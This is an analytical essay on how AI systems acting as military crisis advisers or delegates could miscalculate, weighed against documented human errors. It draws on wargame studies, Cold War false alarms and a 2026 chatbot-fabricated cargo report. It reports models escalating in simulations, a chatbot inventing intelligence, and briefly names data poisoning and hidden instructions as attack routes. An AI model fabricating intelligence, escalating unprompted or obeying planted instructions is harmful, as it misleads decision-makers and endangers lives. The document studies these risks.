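# New sources of miscalculation in AI crisis delegates, and how to weigh them against human error

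## What an AI crisis delegate does and where miscalculation enters

An AI crisis delegate is a computer system that assesses a military or diplomatic crisis on behalf of a state and recommends or chooses that state's moves. Today heads of government, generals and diplomats do this work, and they may be frightened, exhausted or too proud to back down. A machine doesn't have these problems, but it makes other mistakes, including some that people seldom make, so it isn't obvious whether fewer wars would start by mistake if machines replaced people. A fair judgement has to weigh the errors such a system removes against those it adds.

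Delegates differ in how much they may do alone. An adviser processes the intelligence and proposes a response, and a person decides. A full delegate can send its order to the ship or the artillery battery without anyone approving it first. Many arrangements fall between these two. If an officer has only thirty seconds to veto a recommendation, the system is formally an adviser but in practice close to a full delegate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made a similar distinction for autonomous weapons when she told Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield* that a person can take or refuse a language model's recommendation, whereas full automation removes that choice.

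A miscalculation is a harmful move based on a false belief about what is happening, what the rival intends or can do, or how the rival will respond. Here, an AI system "believes" a statement if it treats the statement as true in its later steps, whether or not it has a mind.

### How far armed forces have gone

Most of the public record concerns the United States. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to put leading commercial models in the hands of three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels". Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven flagship projects, comes close to the work of a crisis delegate. Its teams are to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision,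 for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it.

Practice has lagged behind the plan. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put its users at 1.5 million by June. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the military version of ChatGPT supports paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.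 This office work is very different from advising a president on what a rival's fleet is about to do.

Language models also run on classified networks, where Anthropic has said its model Claude does intelligence analysis for the department. Desmarais relays American press reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. Claude's role is unclear, but Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, believes it handled mundane tasks such as sorting satellite images, which people then interpreted. The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and has signed a contract with OpenAI for classified settings. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits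 on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own July principles, which rule out "high-stakes automated decisions" and say the company's role is to help inform decisions, "not make them alone".

So the known systems act as advisers. The Indian Express, citing CNN, described an episode in spring 2026 in which a chatbot-assisted report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. Even then, people gave the orders that followed.

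Supervision of these tools is patchy. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the tool continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the results suggest a problem but don't show how common it is.

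There is little public evidence from outside the United States. Verdi and Khlaaf told Desmarais that no public information shows China integrating AI into its military. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Both accounts could be right, since an ambition leaves less public evidence than a deployed system.

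No public record shows a government handing authority over the use of nuclear weapons to a machine. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the data. The nearest precedent for a nuclear delegate is Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee retaliation after a strike had destroyed the leadership. It could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking human operator.

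A state might go further to make its threats more convincing. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. Participants considered a hypothetical Russian nuclear threat. In one version people controlled the threat, and in the other an automated system would carry it out. Citizens who faced the automated threat were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use the weapons. A leader who can't call off a threat is more convincing, which gives a government some motive to build such a system or claim to have one.

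### From an event to an action

Liao complains that the debate still lacks concrete scenarios of an AI error that starts or widens a war. Here is a small invented one. Two neighbours, Orland and Tesk, share a river border. A flood has washed out a bridge, and one night Tesk sends army engineers to rebuild it. Nothing hostile is going on. Orland has a crisis delegate, which must get from this event to a response in five steps: sensing, reporting, interpreting, forecasting and choosing. A false belief can enter at any step.

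Sensing turns something physical into a detection. A thermal camera picks up long trucks loaded with bridge sections, and Orland's software labels them rocket launchers. Some real software is designed to reduce such errors. Agahi describes a program that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to cut down false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, and it should help where the object resembles past examples.

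The next step is reporting, which turns detections and messages into an account that others can use. Suppose a border post radios that its guards have heard bangs, perhaps from the quarry. A language model condenses forty such messages into one paragraph, changing "bangs" to "shots fired" and leaving out the quarry. Armed forces have good reason to want this sort of tool. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an army captain says that an agent his team built for World Cup security cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The time saved doesn't show whether the faster reports were as accurate, which matters more for a crisis delegate.

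Suppose instead that sensing and reporting both went well. The delegate has accurate reports of army engineers, bridging equipment and a Tesk hospital that has cancelled all leave. It concludes that Tesk is preparing to cross the river in force, when the flood explains all three. This error occurs at the interpreting step, where Agahi thinks AI may be weaker than at detection, because telling a launch from a threat takes political and military context that the system may lack. The error is also hard to check. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company, points out in MeriTalk's article that an AI system can combine its sources into an assessment that no single document contains. He was worried about secrecy, but this also means that nobody can refute the conclusion by looking up one document.

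In forecasting, the delegate predicts how the rival will respond. Orland's delegate considers firing a few shells onto empty ground across the river and predicts that Tesk will pull back, but the Tesk commander has standing orders to answer any shelling at once. No camera could correct this prediction, because it is about something that hasn't happened yet.

The remaining step is choosing, in which the delegate compares the possible moves. Its planning file lists the telephone line between the two border commands as dead, although technicians repaired it last month. So a call to Tesk is not among the options, and the warning shells look like the mildest one. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries similarly that real commanders may receive machine-generated lists of responses that leave out the creative ones.

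Researchers have run the last three steps with machines in full control, but only in simulation. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Payne had three language models play 21 nuclear crises against one another over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. This design lets researchers see where the reasoning went wrong, but it doesn't test what happens when the false belief comes from a real sensor or a hurried field report.

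Errors can add up along the chain. As an illustration, if each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would be right in 0.95⁵ of cases, or about 77%. A careful interpreter can throw out a bad sensor reading, and many errors lead to no harmful move. But an early error can also cause later ones. Once the map shows rocket launchers, for example, bangs from a quarry are much more likely to be mistaken for shots.

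The chain also helps show what international pledges on human control cover. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists commitments to human control over nuclear weapons from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. A broader pledge came in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

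Promises of this kind mostly cover the choosing step. The person who chooses will still rely on whatever the earlier steps produced, and people tend to trust a machine's output. American policy goes further on paper. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision as well as to executing it (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026). But states have no shared definition of "in the loop" (SIPRI, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025), so an officer who reads a machine's summary and passes it on might satisfy the requirement.

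### Loyal and still wrong

Orland's delegate miscalculated: it pursued the aims its state gave it and stayed within its orders, but shelled a repair crew. A rough test for miscalculation is whether the state's own leaders would have rejected the move had they known the facts. If Orland's government had wanted the far bank all along and used the bridge as a pretext, the shelling would have been aggression, and better information would not have prevented it. If the government had told the delegate to hold fire and it fired anyway, that would have been disobedience, which is also serious but calls for different remedies. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because a government that tells its delegate to treat every ambiguous sign as hostile has, in a sense, chosen some of the errors that follow.

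### How a language model produces text

Many of the systems in military offices are large language models, and the way they work explains a good deal about how they go wrong. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next word from the words before it. (Strictly the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After each batch of predictions the program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. Further training favours answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. To write, the model computes a probability for every token it could add to the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

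P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

No term in that product measures whether a sentence is true. The model computes the probability of "the trucks carry bridge sections" the same way it computes the probability of "the trucks carry rockets". Truth affects the result only to the extent that the training, or the documents given to the model, make the true continuation more probable. They often do, which is why people find these systems useful. Developers can also add an external check by connecting the model to a search engine, a database or a sensor feed. That check is only as good as the source and the model's use of the information it receives.

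A crisis is hard for a model because it involves events that happen after the model's training ends. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, calls it "laughable" to plot wartime strategy with systems that can barely keep up with public reporting. That is too sweeping for a model with a live intelligence feed, but some evidence supports him. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting claims to the major chatbots just before publishing its own verdicts, and in five months it found 39 major errors. In some, a chatbot wrongly said that pictures or footage came from Iran or Israel. The count doesn't show how often chatbots err, and claims that need a fact-checker are harder than average, but the claims that circulate on the first night of a border clash presumably are too.

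An AI crisis delegate can err in four ways that set it apart from the people it would replace. It can make statements that none of its sources support, often called hallucination, or misread real sources. It can fail when a crisis differs from the situations used to train and test it (distribution shift). A rival can deceive it by planting material in its training data or hiding instructions in a document it will process. And if two rivals build their delegates on similar models, both delegates can be wrong about the same event at the same time, so neither can correct the other.

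## The human errors a delegate is meant to remove

How useful a delegate is depends on how badly people do the same job. Historians blame many wars partly on leaders' false beliefs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon went through the known biases and noticed that almost all of them favour hawks. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they argue that these biases make leaders find hawkish advisers more persuasive than they should. Because these errors lean towards conflict, they don't cancel out over many crises as random errors partly would, so a delegate without them could prevent some wars.

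Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check.

### Overconfidence

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed about who would win could usually do better by striking a deal that reflected the expected outcome. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a modelling paper on overconfidence in war, examines one explanation for why governments still fight, which is that both sides overestimate their chances.

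Suppose Orland and Tesk, the invented neighbours with the river border, dispute a valley. Orland believes it would win a war with probability p, and Tesk believes it would win with probability q. Fighting would cost them c and d, measured as shares of the valley's value. Orland will then refuse any share smaller than p − c, and Tesk any share smaller than q − d. A peaceful division exists only if

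(p − c) + (q − d) ≤ 1

If two neighbours disputing a valley both estimate their chances of winning a war accurately, the estimates add up to 100% and there is always room for a deal. If each puts its chances at 70% and expects a war to cost it a tenth of the valley's value, each demands at least 60% of the valley, and no split can satisfy both. If each expects to lose a quarter of the value instead, their minimum demands fall to 45% and they can settle despite their overconfidence. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when both sides expect a war to cost them little.

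People overrate themselves in ordinary life. Kahneman and Renshon cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they taught better than their institution's average. They also cite a study in which small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when it was about a third. Expertise doesn't prevent this, since professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students. Culture may matter more, because Japanese participants in one study were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians.

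In a 2006 experiment, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues tested whether excessive optimism is linked to war. People from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, played national leaders in a wargame, after first ranking themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. Most players were too optimistic, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be. Johnson's team later wrote that the results "clearly showed" the link, but Kahneman and Renshon add that the effect was statistically significant only for men.

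Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tried again with more realistic crises in *Dead Certain* (2012). They asked 130 men, mostly students at the University of California at Santa Barbara, to act as US president in a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis, the men chose to make a concession (1 point), negotiate (2) or attack (3), and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies. But no one can know whether an imaginary policy would have worked, so the experiment couldn't show whether the men were overconfident. It also can't show that confidence made anyone aggressive, since a man who already believes in force will both choose it and expect it to work.

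### Reading hostility into a rival's moves

When people explain what someone else did, they give too much weight to the person's character and too little to the situation. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read short essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought of him. Participants who knew the writers had no choice of side still took the essays as evidence of the writers' own views, almost as much as participants who believed the writers had chosen freely.

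Learning about the error doesn't protect people from it, and thinking harder can make it worse. In another experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who spent several minutes imagining their partners' motives and strategies grew more suspicious of them. Enemies make the error selectively. They attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character but its friendly acts to circumstances ("they had to do that"), so friendly acts don't improve their opinion of it.

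People also assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1950 American-led United Nations forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, the border with China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the Chinese had no reason to feel threatened. China had already warned that it would intervene if any forces other than South Korean ones crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas. It then sent almost 800,000 troops and at one point drove the Americans and South Koreans well south of Seoul. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), American leaders then made a second mistake. They were sure they had given China no cause for alarm, so they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the attack.

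Robert Jervis, a political scientist who spent much of his career studying such cases, judged that states overestimate one another's hostility more often than they underestimate it. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces in the mid-1950s, for example, Acheson's successor John Foster Dulles saw a threatening motive. There are famous errors in the other direction too, above all the appeasers' view of Hitler. Jervis hedges his judgement with "it seems", for good reason. A state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the archives open, and scholars study conflicts more than they study peace, so nobody really knows how accurately states that get along perceive each other.

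Some of these errors don't come from bias. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) describes an experiment with playing cards whose suits had the wrong colour. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Decision-makers likewise tend to see what they expect. But Jervis thinks this is often sensible, since no theory fits every fact and a rival may be planting misleading evidence. Churchill didn't weigh each Nazi move with an open mind, and he was right about Hitler. An AI delegate would face the same ambiguous evidence and would also need expectations to interpret it. So even a perfectly calm delegate will sometimes wrongly conclude that an attack is coming.

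### Refusing a certain loss

Most people who have to choose between losing $900 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, even though the average loss is $900 either way. Kahneman and Renshon give two reasons. Someone who is already losing $900 barely feels the extra $100, and people give special weight to certain outcomes, which makes a certain loss particularly hard to accept. In a war, this tempts the losing side to fight on for a slim chance of escape. Leaders are even more tempted if surrender would ruin them personally, because then they have little left to lose by continuing.

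Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 looks like a case of this. Peace would have required Japan to give up its domination of China, which its leaders equated with national survival. They also wrongly expected the Americans to fight a limited war and accept defeat. But Jervis doubts that they needed to expect victory in order to attack. If leaders know the odds and still prefer the gamble, there is no false belief to correct, and a loyal delegate that shared their priorities would attack too.

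A related mistake does involve a false belief. Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Israeli hawks later fought hard against returning it because it would be so valuable if war broke out again. That was true. But Israel's risk of losing a war was the product of two numbers:

P(war and defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat, if there is a war)

Keeping the Sinai lowered Israel's chance of defeat if war came, while returning it could lower the chance of war. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping it meant a 40% chance of war and a 10% chance of defeat in that war, for a total risk of 4%. If returning it cut the chance of war to 5% and doubled the chance of defeat to 20%, the total risk would be only 1%. Kahneman and Renshon think the hawks neglected the chance of war, and decades of peace since Israel agreed to return the land suggest the hawks were wrong. Any computer can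 do this multiplication, but someone still has to do the hard part of supplying the probabilities.

### Stress

Frightened people take in fewer signals and consider fewer options. Kahneman and Renshon add that stress makes people prefer whatever gives them a feeling of control, even if it leads to a worse result. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger plane took off and headed towards it. The ship's combat computer correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The captain ordered his crew to shoot it down, and all 290 people on board died. The US Navy's investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

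This case is among the strongest historical arguments for using a machine, because the sensor and the computer were both correct and the mistake came from people who expected an attack.

### False alarms that people stopped

In three Cold War episodes, by contrast, people caught the error. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

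On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the duty officers doubted the warning, because the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense and the screens at different command posts didn't match. A 46-cent computer chip had failed and was putting twos in place of zeros. It caused another false alarm three days later.

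On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were terrible, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

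Petrov didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He had also learned that an American first strike would be enormous, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate, so five missiles made little sense. The staff who watched the satellite images couldn't see a launch, and ground radar hadn't confirmed one. But radar could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, and waiting for it would have used up much of the time his leaders had to respond. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he hadn't been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

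His reasoning can be written as a small calculation. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is in an attack than in a malfunction. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Petrov thought a malfunction that night was 100 times likelier than an attack, and that a malfunction would show a handful of missiles half the time but a real first strike would do so only one time in a hundred. Then the odds of an attack are

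1/100 × 0.01/0.5 = 1/5,000

Acheson went wrong because he fitted new information to what he already believed. Petrov did the same, but judged correctly because his beliefs happened to be better. All three alarms were false, so we can't tell from them how well the same officers would have recognised a real attack.

A program could have made the checks that ended the 1979 and 1980 alerts, since they mostly involved comparing one source with another. Petrov also needed an idea of how a nuclear war would begin. A current language model may well have one, partly because its training text includes many articles about Petrov. Asking a model what it would do about five missiles is therefore a poor test, because it may just repeat the answer from those articles.

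### Do language models share the biases?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison so far between models and experienced people. Its 214 human participants, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which a swarm of small Chinese militia boats faces an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

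The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, teams recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. The researchers then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play 80 games in each set-up. In the main comparison, a model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts and then stated the team's choices. Newer models are more capable than all three.

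The models' choices broadly resembled the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like people on this measure. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon pick targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at the Chinese boats, and it did so more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in its briefing, even though one of those priorities was avoiding escalation.

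Lamparth and colleagues also checked how a team's first move affected its second. They classified actions as aggressive or de-escalatory and calculated how often an aggressive second move followed each kind of first move.

| Player | Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | Aggressive in move two after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
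| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually turned aggressive in the second move even if they had started peacefully. People did so less often, though the difference between people and GPT-4 is small enough that it could be chance.

The simulated discussions were poor because the experts made short statements and almost never disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A government that asked one of these models to play several advisers, hoping for a range of opinions, would have got the same opinion from each.

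The experiment can't show whether models are less biased than people. The researchers told the models to imitate human players, so the results partly measure imitation. The human experts were playing a game in which nobody could die, so they too mostly lacked the fear that a machine is supposed to remove.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and options as human players. The players were students in American university programmes who had taken part in four exercises on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group played one country or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political choice in each round, from menus of three to six options.

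In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise didn't have, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. With three to six options on each menu, picking at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so second-round agreement was hardly better than chance. But the students had announced and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds at once. The lower agreement isn't surprising, because the models' second-round choices followed from first-round results they had made up themselves.

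Every model chose significantly harsher actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, by a moderate amount. GPT-4o classified about a third of the models' explanations (34% to 38%) as appealing mainly to stability and de-escalation, but its instructions also placed deterrence and signalling to adversaries in that category. An explanation such as "we must show strength to keep the peace" would therefore count, so the figure does not necessarily mean that the models argued for de-escalation while escalating.

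Solopova and colleagues stress that agreement with people isn't the same as good judgement. If the students chose badly, a model that disagreed with them may have chosen well. The study also can't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, so even 54% agreement is hard to call high or low.

### Which errors would go and which would stay

A delegate plausibly removes the errors that come from physical stress and career interests. It doesn't panic, so it shouldn't misread a climbing plane for the reason the *Vincennes* crew did. It also has no office to lose, so it lacks a failing leader's private motive to keep gambling. These gains are much clearer for a full delegate than for an adviser, which leaves the frightened or ambitious person in charge. American leaders knew about China's warnings in 1950 and went ahead anyway, and they might also have ignored an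 AI adviser that repeated them.

Other errors probably survive because a language model learns from what people write. Jervis points out that threatening acts, such as crises and invasions, attract far more attention than cooperative ones. American statesmen took little notice, for instance, when the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War. If writers dwell on threats in the same way, a model's training text will contain many more accounts of rivals attacking than backing down. Jervis also suspected that having been right about Hitler made Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, quicker to see another Hitler in Egypt's president Nasser. A model could pick up the same habit from the many comparisons with Hitler in its training text. It may also pick up people's aversion to sure losses, since people argue that way in print.

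Most of this is inference from how the models learn, but some direct evidence supports it. Researchers have found that models' forecasting biases resemble people's, and the models in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises misjudged their opponents. Developers can correct some inherited errors by making a delegate calculate explicitly, as in the Sinai example, but they can't remove the errors that come from ambiguous evidence.

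There is little evidence on how models compare with officials in a crisis, either in overconfidence or in readiness to see hostility. Neither of the two comparisons measured this. To do so, researchers would need games in which they know the rival's real intentions and each side's real chances, so that they could count how often people and models misjudge them. They would also need to put the human players under real pressure, which is hard to do ethically. Even if delegates made fewer errors, they might not always make war less likely. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a state that doesn't start a war because it doesn't know it is in danger. If a delegate recognized the danger, the state might start that war.

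## Fabricated and misread intelligence

In spring 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had got the ship's cargo wrong (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026). The chatbot was used only for advice, and a person passed on its mistake, but the incident is close to the kind of miscalculation that critics of AI crisis delegates worry about.

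### The Chinese ship

An analyst at US Special Operations Command was working on intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified some of the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

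Commanders believed the report. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials rechecked the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and realised that the cargo had been misidentified. They stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

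This account comes from four people CNN didn't name. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions, as The Indian Express notes, and the many later articles mostly retell CNN's. The widely quoted line that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. But that portal is allowed to handle only unclassified data, so an analyst who used it for signals intelligence would have been breaking the rules. Whether the chatbot was commercial or government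 may not matter much for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got its evidence. In The Indian Express, the analyst gave it the signals intelligence and the public information. In Hindustan Times, the analyst asked about the manifest, and the chatbot itself combined public information with signals intelligence from government holdings. If the Hindustan Times version is right, the software selected the evidence, and the analyst may never have seen the intercept on which the conclusion depended. The analyst had at least handled all the evidence if the Indian Express version is right.

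It also isn't clear whether the chatbot fabricated the cargo or misread a real source. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps. Many ordinary factories use them, as do uranium enrichment plants, so a model that turned "vacuum pumps" into "enrichment equipment" would have misread a real entry. If the manifest listed only furniture and the model wrote "centrifuge parts", it would have fabricated them. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says the chatbot "invented" the cargo details, but also reports that nobody has disclosed which material it misidentified, which outsiders would need to know to determine which error it made.

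Preventing a repeat requires different checks for fabrication and misreading. An officer can expose a fabrication by asking to see the line in the manifest. If the model misread the entry for vacuum pumps, the line will be there, and the officer will need to know something about uranium enrichment to recognize the mistake.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An experienced officer might well distrust a page of chatbot output, but once the finding was in the standard format, it looked like any other intelligence report. Ynetnews points out that decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. TechRadar adds that it is not publicly known which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

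One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. The claim is plausible but includes no count, and a count would miss errors that nobody noticed.

Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general (the agencies' own watchdogs) unrestricted access to the case. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", and notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened. In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed briefing by 11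 November. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes them as saying the near-miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China".

These letters are requests and add no evidence. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) describes Warner as the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may soon be able to do more than make requests.

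The senators wrote that professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of all intelligence reports. Human analysts have never met such a standard, and they once made a very similar mistake.

### The *Yinhe*

In July 1993 the United States told China it had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on its way to the Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have industrial uses but can also be used to make chemical weapons. China denied they were on board. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which sat in international waters for about three weeks while governments argued over where it could dock. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, and by 4 September had established that it carried neither chemical. The US government refused to apologise and said it had acted in good faith.

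The false claim in 1993 led the United States to hold up a ship for weeks and have it searched, whereas in 2026 officials noticed the mistake before anyone boarded. Two cases can't settle whether people or chatbots analyse cargo better, but they help show how the errors differ.

One difference is speed. The *Yinhe* dispute left weeks for China to deny the claim and for both governments to agree on an inspection. The public accounts of the 2026 case don't give the time between the chatbot's answer and the first aircraft taking off. But some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, which leaves less time for a denial or a check. AI is only partly responsible for this, because a government can still take weeks to act on a report it receives within minutes.

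When a model fabricates a claim, investigators have no original source to check. False intelligence from people usually has a source they can go back to, such as an informant who lied or the recording of an intercept that somebody mistranslated. An officer can ask the model where its claim came from, but it will generate the explanation the same way it generated the claim, and the explanation may be just as false.

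Doubt also gets lost more easily in AI-written reports. An analyst who isn't sure tends to write "possibly", or hesitates when the commander asks a question. A model can write just as fluently when it is filling a gap as when it is copying a line from the manifest, and a second AI step that rewrites the text can easily drop a "may". People drop caveats too. American officials in 1993 were publicly confident about a claim that was false. Humans have only a modest advantage here, which is that an analyst who has doubts can at least report them when asked.

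### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to the statistics of early training and the way developers score models afterwards.

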